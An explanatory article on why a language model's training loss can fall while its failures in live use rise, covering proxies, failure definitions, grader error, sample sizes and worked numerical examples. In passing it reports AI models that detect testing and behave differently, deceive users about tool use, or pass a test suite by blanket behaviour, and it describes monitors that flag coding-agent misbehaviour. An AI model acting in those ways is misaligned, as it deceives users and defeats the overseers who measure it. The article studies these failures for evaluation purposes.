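# Why training loss can fall while failures in production rise

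## What a training loss measures and what a production failure rate measures

Developers train a machine-learning model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve a score computed on example data. That score is usually a *loss*, which training reduces. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn this way from very large collections of text. Users see the system's answers rather than its loss, and some of those answers are wrong, harmful or unhelpful. The *production failure rate* is the share of real uses that end in such a failure, where "production" means live service as opposed to testing.

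Training loss and the production failure rate often improve together, which is why teams rely on the loss. But the loss can keep falling while users run into more failures, because the two numbers average different things.

### Loss, one token at a time

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model in their example gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If the real text continues with "all", the loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

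```
loss = −ln p(correct next token) = −ln 0.44 ≈ 0.82
```

If the text had continued with "that", the loss would have been −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The loss would be zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. How the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens does not affect the loss at that position.

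For a text of T predictions, the loss is the average of these values:

```
cross-entropy loss = (1/T) × Σ −ln p(next token | all the tokens before it)
```

*Cross-entropy* measures how far a predicted distribution is from the correct one. Here the correct distribution puts all its probability on the token that actually came next, so the general formula simplifies to the one above. Papers also report perplexity (the exponential of the loss) and bits per byte, which give the same information on other scales.

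When training loss is calculated, the model reads the true preceding text at every position, even where it would have written something else. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. In live use there is no true text, so the model reads the tokens it has already picked, and an early mistake stays in the context.

A model can lower its loss on the training examples by memorising them. Teams therefore keep some examples, the *validation set*, out of training and compute the loss on them to compare models or checkpoints (saved states of one model during training). In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) held back 5 million documents from Dolma-3, an open text collection, and used the loss on those documents to choose between training settings.

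### What counts as a failure, and out of what

A production failure rate needs more decisions than a loss does. Somebody has to say what a failure is, something has to label the outputs (a person, a program or another model, called the *grader*), and somebody has to say which uses belong in the denominator. With those fixed, the rate is:

```
production failure rate = average over real inputs x of Pr(the deployed system fails on x)
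```

The formula for the production failure rate includes a probability because most language systems pick their tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. It gives a rate because the number of failures also rises when more people use the product.

A hypothetical support assistant receives 90% routine requests and 10% hard ones. It fails on 0.5% of the routine requests and 8% of the hard ones, so its production failure rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 8%, or 1.25%.

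*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), defines the realised prevalence of a misbehaviour as its frequency once a given model is live. The researchers tracked 20 categories, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. A language model with a fixed prompt graded the last reply in each conversation. The researchers validated these graders but warn that they may still be imperfect. The production failure rate is therefore also a measurement with errors of its own, though it is much closer than training loss to what people care about.

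### The chain from loss to live behaviour

A *proxy* is a quantity people measure in place of the outcome they care about. Teams that build language models use a chain of proxies. They use training loss as a proxy for validation loss, validation loss as a proxy for scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) or for a reward score, and those scores as a proxy for behaviour in live use.

Training already computes the training loss, so measuring it takes no extra work. Measuring validation loss takes one pass over stored text, and nobody has to judge an answer. Validation loss is also steady from checkpoint to checkpoint. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that accuracy on single tasks varies considerably between checkpoints, particularly in small models, which makes it a poor way to choose between two similar training runs. A team that needs to compare many combinations of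 settings quickly will therefore compare their validation losses.

Benchmarks measure something closer to performance in real use than training loss does. In their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin give the example of MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas, and call accuracy on it a "useful proxy" for reasoning and factual knowledge. For agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools), teams write their own test suites. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes tests that run during development without real users. According to the guide, code-based graders are fast and cheap, while human graders set the standard for quality but are slow and expensive.

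The first two stages of training, pretraining and learning to follow instructions, both reduce cross-entropy. The reward score enters in the third stage. Developers collect pairs of answers, people usually mark which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning or a similar method makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Reinforcement learning works by raising a score, so from this stage on developers may track a number that rises during training instead of one that falls, though it is still a proxy.

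Live behaviour is the last link and the one teams can check least beforehand, because it doesn't exist until the release. Williams and colleagues give three reasons why teams can learn little from ordinary safety tests about how *often* something will go wrong. The tests may cover too few of the ways people use a product. Testers pick prompts because they are difficult or likely to provoke a failure, so the failure rate on them differs from the rate in ordinary traffic. And models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. The tests are still useful for finding out whether a model can fail badly under pressure, which is a large part of their purpose.

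### Where the two formulas can come apart

Here are the two quantities side by side, with *w* for the weights and *S* for the whole system that users reach:

| | Average over | Of this quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | stored examples (x, y) | −ln p(y given x), from the weights w |
| Production failure rate | real inputs x | Pr(S fails on x) |

Every column hides at least one way for the loss to improve while the failure rate gets worse.

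Training loss measures how much probability a model assigns to a piece of text, but a user usually wants something else from that text. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its work with the sentence "Your flight has been booked". That may be exactly the sentence a model should expect at the end of a booking conversation, and a model that predicts it confidently will have a low loss there, but the customer wants to know whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

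The inputs can also differ. If hard requests grow from a tenth of the invented assistant's traffic to a fifth, its failure rate rises from 1.25% to 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 2%. The model hasn't changed, so its loss on the stored validation set stays the same. If the team had also shipped a slightly better model in the meantime, the loss would have fallen while failures rose by more than half.

Then there is the system. A validation loss belongs to a set of weights, whereas users reach those weights through a good deal of other machinery, the *serving stack*: hardware, prompts, tools, and the code that picks each token. A single setting in that code, the temperature, is enough to show the effect. It sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the system draws a token. In the textbook's example, the unlikely word "that" has a probability of 8% at the normal temperature of 1. At a temperature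 of 0.5 it drops to 2%, and at 10 it climbs to 23%. If "that" happens to be the wrong word, the failure rate moves a great deal, and a validation loss computed at the normal temperature doesn't move at all. With agents the surrounding software matters even more, and Anthropic accordingly treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and its software together. (Engineers can sometimes measure the effect of changed inputs and the effect of a changed system separately, as Williams and colleagues did for one of OpenAI's models.)

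The remaining difference is in where the weights came from, which the formulas don't show. A team that computes a proxy for two finished models only observes them. Once the team trains on the proxy, or tries fifty variants and keeps the one with the best score, it selects for whatever raises the score, some of which is useless. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a test suite that checks whether an agent searches the web when it should, but has no cases where it shouldn't. An agent that searches every time will pass. A high score may have been decent evidence of good judgement about searching before anyone optimised against the suite, but it is much weaker evidence afterwards, even though the suite hasn't changed.

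These differences can add up or cancel out. A team might release a model with a higher loss alongside a better prompt and see fewer complaints. So when training loss and the production failure rate move in opposite directions, that alone doesn't identify the cause.

### When the proxy is a good guide

Loss is still a meaningful measure. Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters (weights), some on fresh text, some on repeated text and some on paraphrases. When they plotted benchmark results against validation loss, the runs fell onto a single curve, so the loss was enough to predict the benchmark result, however the model had reached it.

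That is good evidence for the middle of the chain, with some limits. The models are small by current standards and share one architecture and one source of text. On the harder benchmarks, models of this size score close to chance, so the study used the probability they gave to the right answer instead of accuracy. For those tasks, the result amounts to one loss predicting another. The other half of the result uses mean accuracy on five tasks, so it doesn't have this problem.

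Small differences in loss are a less reliable guide to accuracy. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested ways of altering a limited supply of text during training, using models with 150 million parameters. Every model trained on altered text had a lower loss than the baseline and beat its mean accuracy of 41.0%. But the ranking by loss didn't match the ranking by accuracy, and a gap of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two percentage points of accuracy. The paper attributes the mismatch to noise in the individual task scores, which is plausible for models of that size.

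Noise seems less likely to explain some other results. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared the loss of models after pretraining with their accuracy on reasoning tasks after further training. Lower loss tended to go with better accuracy. In three of its five groups of models, though, some models with lower loss did worse than models with higher loss, and the training setting that gave the lowest loss didn't always give the best final model.

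The clearest case of a model's performance getting worse as its loss improved comes from outside language. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) trained models on EEG recordings of the brain's electrical signals. Between two checkpoints of one model, the pretraining loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, but the model's score after further training on its intended tasks also fell, from 59.05% to 57.07%. A second model lost about two points in the same way, with declines on 16 of 23 tasks, so a single odd benchmark can't explain the drop.

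All of these studies measure performance on benchmarks, not in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between the two and concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour. Its evidence includes a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

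In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) list 28 cases from education, software engineering, health care and law where they see a good score alongside a poor outcome for the people concerned, though in several cases they infer the harm from older or laboratory studies. They include only cases where score and outcome diverged and describe no search or sampling method, so the list can't be used to estimate how common such divergence is among deployed systems.

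## How to tell whether failures in production have really increased

Bug reports can increase even when a system hasn't become less reliable, for example because usage has grown. Suppose a service handles 1 million requests a month and fails on 10 in every 1,000, or 10,000 a month. A year later it handles 2 million requests a month and fails on 6 in every 1,000. The failure rate has dropped by 40%, but users now run into 12,000 failures a month, 20% more than before.

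The number of failures matters to support staff, who have more complaints to answer, and to anyone adding up the total harm. An engineer who wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one needs the failure rate. The number of reports is an even less direct measure of reliability, because only some failures reach the team. If users reported 2% of failures in the first year, the team received 200 reports a month. If the team then put a "report a problem" button under every answer and the share rose to 5%, it received 600 a month, so reports tripled even though the system had become more reliable.

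A team can measure the failure rate directly by grading the outputs for a random sample of real requests and dividing the number of failures by the sample size. The result depends on how the team samples the requests and grades the outputs.

### What the team counts as a failure

Even experts disagree about what counts as a failure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes written guides to good and bad replies in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance on the chatbot. When clinicians judged whether the model's replies were acceptable, they agreed 71–77% of the time. OpenAI also warns that it keeps revising the guides and its measuring tools, so later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. A team that tightens its definition of failure in March will count more failures that month even if the model's behavior hasn't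 changed. It can check for this by regrading stored outputs from February under the new definition.

A grader can also apply a definition the team never intended. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model scored 0.868 on difficult conversations involving hateful content, down from its predecessor's 0.943 (higher is better). OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations.

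The overall failure rate can also rise while the rate of serious failures stays the same. For the same system card, OpenAI replayed its own staff's coding sessions with both models and had a monitoring model rate any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often in several categories, but nearly all of the misbehaviour was low-severity. The rate at level 3 was 0.01% for both models, and neither reached level 4.

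### Per claim, per answer or per user

In the same 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as do 0.01% of messages. These are signs of distress in users and not failures of the model, but failures behave the same way: one bad message among many is enough to put a user in the numerator. (In a 2025 incident at Anthropic, a routing fault likewise hit a larger share of users than of requests.)

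Changing the denominator can even reverse a comparison. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares two of its older models, o3 and GPT-4o. o3 did slightly better per claim, with 12.7% of its claims incorrect against 12.9% for GPT-4o. But it did worse per response, with 22.0% of its responses containing at least one major incorrect claim against 20.6% for GPT-4o. The differences are small, but a reversal is to be expected because o3 also made more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8), so each response had more chances to include an error.

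If each claim is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, an answer with k claims contains an error with probability

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If a model makes ten claims per answer and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, 18% of its answers will contain an error. A hypothetical successor that gets only 1.5% of its claims wrong but makes fifteen per answer will have an error in 20% of its answers. Although each claim is a quarter less likely to be false, a reader who needs the whole answer to be right is worse off.

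The share of claims that are false can fall more than the share of responses that contain an error. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error. GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained errors only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

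Retries cause a similar problem for systems that carry out tasks. If a user's first two attempts at a task fail and the third succeeds, two of the three requests have failed but the task has not. If another user gives up after two failed attempts, the failure rate is 100% both per request and per task. The rate per task separates these two users much better than the rate per request, although it leaves out the time the first user lost. A team that has the resources will track both rates.

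### Who reports, and when

Drug regulators have the same trouble with voluntary reports. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, describes regulatory guidance against using such reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs. The problem is arguably worse with a chatbot, because a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to report it, so the most convincing errors are the least likely to be reported.

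A lack of reported failures is weaker evidence that failures are rare when fewer users have responded. *Missing data as data* uses the example of a city with no reported burglaries. If 99% of residents have answered and none reports a burglary, burglary is at least rare, but the same result is much weaker evidence if only 10% have answered. Most products are closer to the 10% case, with feedback from only a small share of users.

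The OpenAI comparisons of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 above also relied on user reports. OpenAI tested the models on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, and it describes the GPT-5.5 set as hallucination-prone cases, not a representative sample of traffic. This is a sensible way to check known problems, but such a set is unlikely to include conversations that an earlier model handled well and the new one would get wrong.

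Some failures also take time to surface. A user may discover a mistake in a tax calculation months later, when the tax office writes. If 40% of the eventual reports about any week's requests arrive within that week and the rest arrive over the next two months, the latest week will always appear to have 60% fewer failures than it will once all the reports are in. If the team sorts reports by the day they arrive, the new version can look worse than it is, because complaints about the old version will keep arriving after the new one is out. The team can avoid both errors by sorting failures by the date of the request and comparing versions after the same waiting time.

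Then there are the requests themselves. People who find that a system handles their easy work start giving it harder work. The support assistant from the previous section failed on 1.25% of requests when a tenth of them were hard. A better version fails on 0.4% of routine requests, down from 0.5%, and on 6% of hard ones, down from 8%. Customers notice, and hard requests grow to 30% of the total:

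```
0.7 × 0.4% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.08%
```

The new assistant is better at both kinds of request but fails more often overall. On the old mix of requests, it would have failed 0.96% of the time. Customers now experience a failure rate of 2.08%. To tell whether the release made the assistant worse, the team has to compare 0.96% with the old assistant's 1.25%. That comparison requires recording how hard each request was, using a measure that doesn't depend on whether the assistant succeeded.

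### How many cases it takes

Serious failures are often rare enough that a sample contains none at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving gives the upper end of the range the data still allow:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,  so  p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n
```

If 1,000 outputs contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. To support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 clean outputs in a row. This is the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of outputs to get the upper limit at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives an expression for other confidence levels, and at 99% the 3 becomes about 4.6. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for medical trials with more than 30 participants,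 but adds that it matters how thoroughly anyone looked for problems. This matters just as much for software. If a grader catches only one failure in five, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5% even when it flags none of the 1,000 outputs.

Independence matters here as well. Ten prompts run a hundred times each give a thousand outputs but cover only ten situations.

Detecting a change takes far more data than most people expect. Take a failure rate of 1.0% that may have risen to 1.2%. With 5,000 graded outputs from each version, the team would expect about 50 failures from the old one and 60 from the new. Two identical systems would produce a gap of that size about one time in three. Statisticians usually ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (the *power*) and a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction when nothing has changed. The number of cases for each version, or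 arm, is then approximately

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²
  = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0119) / 0.002²
  ≈ 43,000
```

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm limit and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.12%, also a relative increase of 20%, takes about 430,000 cases in each arm. The same arithmetic limits what A/B tests and canary releases can detect. Most teams can't afford to pay people to read that many outputs, so they use automatic graders, usually language models.

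### When the grader makes mistakes

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable outputs it does not flag. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity.

When failures are rare, most of the outputs a grader flags can be false positives. Suppose 100,000 outputs have a true failure rate of 0.1%, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 90 of the 100 real failures and 999 of the 99,900 acceptable outputs. The measured failure rate is then about 1.1%, about eleven times the true one, and roughly 92% of the flags are wrong. OpenAI makes the same point about its mental-health monitoring, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for it may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

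The grader's false positives also make trends hard to read. If the true failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the flagged rate rises only from 1.09% to 1.18%, which is easy to miss. If the true rate stays at 0.1% but the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, perhaps because the new model's writing style triggers more false flags, the flagged rate rises to 1.29%, a larger increase than the doubling of real failures produced. Something like this may have happened with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's tests on ordinary ChatGPT prompts suggested that the model fabricated facts more often than its predecessor. The company suspects that its software for removing personal details from conversations caused false positives, possibly more for one model than the other, but it had not settled the question when it published.

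When a team knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation for language-model graders. Flags come from real failures and from false positives, so

```
flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)
```

and solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

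```
true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

In the example this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, the 0.1% we started with.

The correction for grader error matters most when flags are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar criticisms. It puts the model's sensitivity at 87.1% and its specificity at 96.8%. At those values, the correction barely changes a raw rate of 20% but lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

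But that is also where the correction is most fragile. If the grader in the 0.1% example has a false-positive rate of 1.0% but the team believes it is 1.1%, the formula returns a negative failure rate. To estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points, the team would need people to label about 38,000 acceptable outputs. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this problem in recommendation systems. For one film catalogue, the estimate of specificity rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

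The correction also fails when the grader flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When the flagged rate is zero, the formula can't return anything above zero, whatever the true rate. In a later set of 220 conversations, the grading model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the pass/fail check ignored those notes and failed a conversation only for a crash, a missing reply or a broken hard-coded rule. The researchers generated these test conversations to be difficult, so the miss rate on live orders could well be lower. Human reviewers miss defects too. When two annotators read the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9.

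To compare two versions, the grader must also make the same kinds of mistake on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The grader was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, where its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 (guessing gives 1), and noticeably better on Qwen's. The correction divides by this sum minus one, so a weak grader magnifies every error in the numerator.

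Fiedler correctly found Gemma ahead with a different method, which starts from human labels on each model's own outputs and uses the grader only to refine them. This method still overstated Gemma's lead, putting it at about 15 points. If a team suspects that a new release fails more often, it needs fresh human labels from both releases, because labels from an older model are a poor basis for correcting the grader's scores on a newer one.

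New kinds of failure are even harder to detect. OpenAI tested the monitor from its GPT-5.5 coding study by deleting the description of a known type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to simulate an unforeseen type. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the level-3 cases at level 3, though it rated 95% of them at level 2 or above. Sensitivity measured on familiar failures is likely to overstate sensitivity to unfamiliar ones.

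### Small chances over many runs

The formula for errors in a long answer also applies to repeated use. If each run has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 runs is 63%. So as people use the product more, the share of users who have seen a failure can grow even if the failure rate per run holds steady or falls. Similarly, an agent that needs 50 steps in a row to succeed, each with a 1% chance of failing, fails on about 39% of its tasks.

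The share of prompts that fail at least once in repeated testing depends on how failures are spread across prompts. One system might fail 1% of the time on every prompt, while another always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Their average failure rates are identical, so running each prompt once can't distinguish them. If a tester runs each prompt 100 times, the first system will fail at least once on about 63% of prompts and the second on only 1%.

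In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) borrowed repeated trials from electronics stress testing. The study used 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and weapons. Four models each answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, labelled each answer as safe, harmful, gibberish or "non-refusal", which covers answers that avoid a harmful request without clearly declining it, including cautious academic discussion.

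For two of the models, Broadwater calculated the failure rate at temperature 0 under three definitions:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.36% | 1.26% | 4.25 |
| Harmful answers and non-refusals | 19.50% | 1.72% | 11.37 |
| Harmful answers, non-refusals and gibberish | 19.50% | 7.82% | 2.49 |

Gemma does worse than GPT-OSS in every row, but the size of the gap depends almost entirely on how failure is defined. Gemma often failed to refuse outright and never produced gibberish, whereas GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time and rarely failed to refuse.

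Broadwater's main claim is that shallow testing hides such differences. With three runs per prompt, the two models had nearly equal safety scores, 0.978 for Gemma and 0.989 for GPT-OSS. A safe answer scores 1, a non-refusal 0.5 and anything else 0, so the label rates from the 100-run test imply scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. Using three runs instead of 100 makes the average noisier but doesn't systematically raise it, so something besides the number of runs must have differed between the two measurements. The study also found fewer prompts with no failures after 100 runs than after three, as expected for any system that fails some of the time.

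The assumption that runs are independent is also weakest at temperature 0, where the system picks the most probable token every time and repeated answers should mostly agree. Broadwater treats independence as an approximation and warns that the uncertainty estimates may be too narrow if the runs aren't independent. Higher temperatures didn't always increase failures. Failure rates barely changed for three models, and GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

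Using the broadest definition of failure, Broadwater calculates 19,504 expected failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,821 for GPT-OSS. These figures would apply to a service only if all its users' prompts were like the 90 tested. The labels come from a single grader, with a manual check of 100 of the 72,620 outputs.

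## How average loss can fall while wrong answers become more common

Even when the measurements are correct, a new model can give more wrong answers than the old one while having a lower loss on the same questions. Loss averages the logarithms of probabilities, while a failure rate counts wrong outputs. A model can lower its average loss by becoming surer of answers it already got right, even if it gets more of the others wrong.

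### Ten yes/no questions

Suppose two models answer the same ten yes/no questions, and the system always shows users the more probable answer. The answer shown is wrong whenever the model assigns the correct answer a probability below 0.5.

| | Probability of the right answer | Mean loss | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 on nine questions, 0.4 on one | 0.55 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.95 on eight questions, 0.3 on two | 0.28 | 2 |

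The losses come from the formula for a single prediction, −ln p:

```
A: (9 × 0.511 + 1 × 0.916) / 10 = 0.55
B: (8 × 0.051 + 2 × 1.204) / 10 = 0.28
```

Model B has half the loss of model A but makes twice as many errors. Nearly all of the reduction in loss comes from eight questions that both models answer correctly. Raising the probability of a right answer from 0.6 to 0.95 lowers the loss on that question by 0.46 but doesn't change the answer the user sees.

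Loss does put a ceiling on errors. If some other answer beats the right one, the right one has a probability of at most one half, so every error adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total:

```
share of wrong answers ≤ mean loss / 0.69
```

At model B's loss, up to four of the ten answers could be wrong, and at model A's up to seven. Both models make far fewer mistakes than these ceilings allow, so we can't use the ceilings to tell which model makes fewer. To guarantee an error rate under 1% from its loss alone, a model would need a loss below 0.007. Language models with a billion parameters typically have a loss of 2 or 3 per token on ordinary text, partly because most sentences can continue in several reasonable ways.

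The comparison also depends on how the system picks its answer. If it samples answers from the model's probabilities, model A is wrong 42% of the time and model B only 18%, so the model with the lower loss is also more reliable.

### A few decisive tokens in a long answer

A few wrong tokens can make a long answer wrong. In a letter about a tax bill, the amounts and dates matter much more than whether the letter opens with "I am happy to" or "I am glad to", but the average loss gives every token the same weight.

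Take an answer of 1,000 tokens, of which 10 are decisive. After more training, the loss on the 990 routine tokens falls from 0.30 to 0.25, while the loss on the decisive ones rises from 0.10 to 0.15:

```
before: (990 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.10) / 1,000 = 0.298
after:  (990 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.15) / 1,000 = 0.249
```

The mean loss has fallen by 16%. To find the chance that all ten decisive tokens are right, turn each loss back into a probability, e^(−loss), and multiply:

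```
before: e^(−10 × 0.10) = 37%
after:  e^(−10 × 0.15) = 22%
```

So the share of answers with at least one wrong figure rises from 63% to 78%. A much larger decline in accuracy would also go unnoticed in the mean loss, which would return to 0.298 only if the loss on each decisive token reached 5.05. At that loss, the model gives the right figure a probability of 0.6%.

This calculation assumes that the system samples each token at temperature 1. If it always chose the most probable token, and the loss were spread evenly over the ten tokens, every figure would be right both before and after, because a loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of 86%. If instead nine tokens were near-certain and one had a loss of 1.5, the average would be the same, but the right token would have a probability of only 22% at that position, and another token would probably have a higher one. Random sampling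 therefore helps the lower-loss model in the yes/no example and hurts it in the tax letter.

A team can detect this kind of decline by computing the loss on the decisive tokens separately. This is easy when those tokens are the amounts in a form letter, but much harder for an open-ended answer, because somebody first has to decide which words make the answer right or wrong.

### A skill that gets worse while loss improves

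*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) recorded this in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published 154 checkpoints from each training run. The test prompts were unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". An answer counted as correct if the model gave the name mentioned once a higher probability than the name mentioned twice, so guessing would score 50%.

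The model with 160 million parameters began near 50%, dropped to 31.7% at training step 2,000, and later rose to almost 100%. Meanwhile, its loss on a fixed sample of its training text fell at every checkpoint examined around the dip, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

The dip also appeared in nine other runs of the same model, each with a different random seed, data order or set of starting weights. All nine fell below 50%, and their lows averaged 27.7%. Models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters dipped too. With new names and sentence templates, the 160-million-parameter model still scored only 34.2% at its low point.

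Dahiya and Blondin traced the decline to the order in which the model's attention heads develop. These components carry information from earlier words to the current position, and some of them start copying the repeated name forward before another learns to suppress it. When the researchers replaced the copying heads' output with an average taken from prompts without a repeated name, all four models they tested shifted towards the right answer. At step 2,000, the head that would later suppress the repeated name gave it less than 1% of its attention. Putting that head's final weights into the early checkpoint produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring, depending on the model.

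Copying a name that has just appeared is probably a good guess in a lot of ordinary text. That would explain why copying could reduce average loss while causing wrong answers on this particular kind of sentence, though the experiments don't test this explanation directly.

At the low point, the model gave the wrong name an average probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%. If it had been generating text freely, it would usually have continued with some other word, so the 31.7% describes its preference between the two names, not the answers a user would have read. The dip also came in the first 3,000 of 143,000 steps, long before anyone would release such a model. The dip is good evidence that a falling average loss can hide a declining skill, but these experiments don't show whether skills decline like this late in the training of large models.

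### When loss and multiple-choice accuracy separate

Loss can also rise while accuracy improves. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary next-token model with 1 billion parameters on 1.5 billion tokens of text, repeating the text 64 times. The model's validation loss eventually started rising, which engineers normally interpret as overfitting, where a model fits its training examples more closely but new text less well. But its accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks kept improving.

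This happens because evaluators often score such benchmarks by computing the model's loss on the text of each option and treating the option with the lowest loss as the model's choice. Suppose the right option has a loss of 2.0 and the best wrong one 2.2. If further training raises these to 3.0 and 3.6, the model has become worse at predicting both texts, but the right option's lead has grown from 0.2 to 0.6. Ni and colleagues plotted the losses on right and wrong options and found that both rose once overfitting set in, while the gap between them continued to widen.

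They suggest that repetition makes the model overconfident about certain stretches of text, so that its occasional mistakes there produce very high loss. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 on seven yes/no questions and 0.4 on three. After more training, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.0001 on one. Its errors drop from three to one, but its mean loss rises from 0.52 to 0.93 because the one confident mistake has a loss of 9.2.

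In reverse order, the same numbers describe a model that lowers its loss by hedging but makes three times as many errors. This time the error rate also rises when answers are sampled at random from the model's probabilities, from 11% to 39%.

The finding about rising loss holds for heavy repetition of a small collection of text, and even there rising loss isn't always harmless. When Ni and colleagues trained next-token models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens repeated 96 times, the larger models did worse than the smaller ones on both benchmarks and validation loss. They also compared training on low-, medium- and high-quality text. Benchmark results improved with quality, but the medium-quality text gave the lowest validation loss, so a team that chose its data by validation loss would have missed the text with the best benchmark results.

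Loss can also fall while accuracy stays about the same. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested open models from the OPT and Pythia families on 250 mathematics questions from the MMLU benchmark. Across OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1, but accuracy stayed between 19.2% and 20.4%. On arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31% as loss fell.

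The loss figures don't require Marín's conclusion that the larger models learn to give wrong answers confidently. In the usual form of the formula, a loss of 3.1 means that the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 4.5%, and a loss of 2.1 means about 12%. If the larger models had learned only that one of the four answer letters should come next, the probability of all four would rise together, and loss would fall without the models getting any better at choosing among them. An accuracy of 20% is also close to what guessing would produce, since guesses on 250 four-option questions typically score between about 20% and 30%.

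The study is weak evidence for other reasons too. It dates from January 2024, has one author, and in a separate experiment reports MMLU scores of 50% and 43.8% for two of the same OPT models without explaining the difference. It is quite plausible that accuracy stays flat on a test that is too hard for the models, but these numbers don't establish a permanent ceiling.

### How many tasks follow the loss

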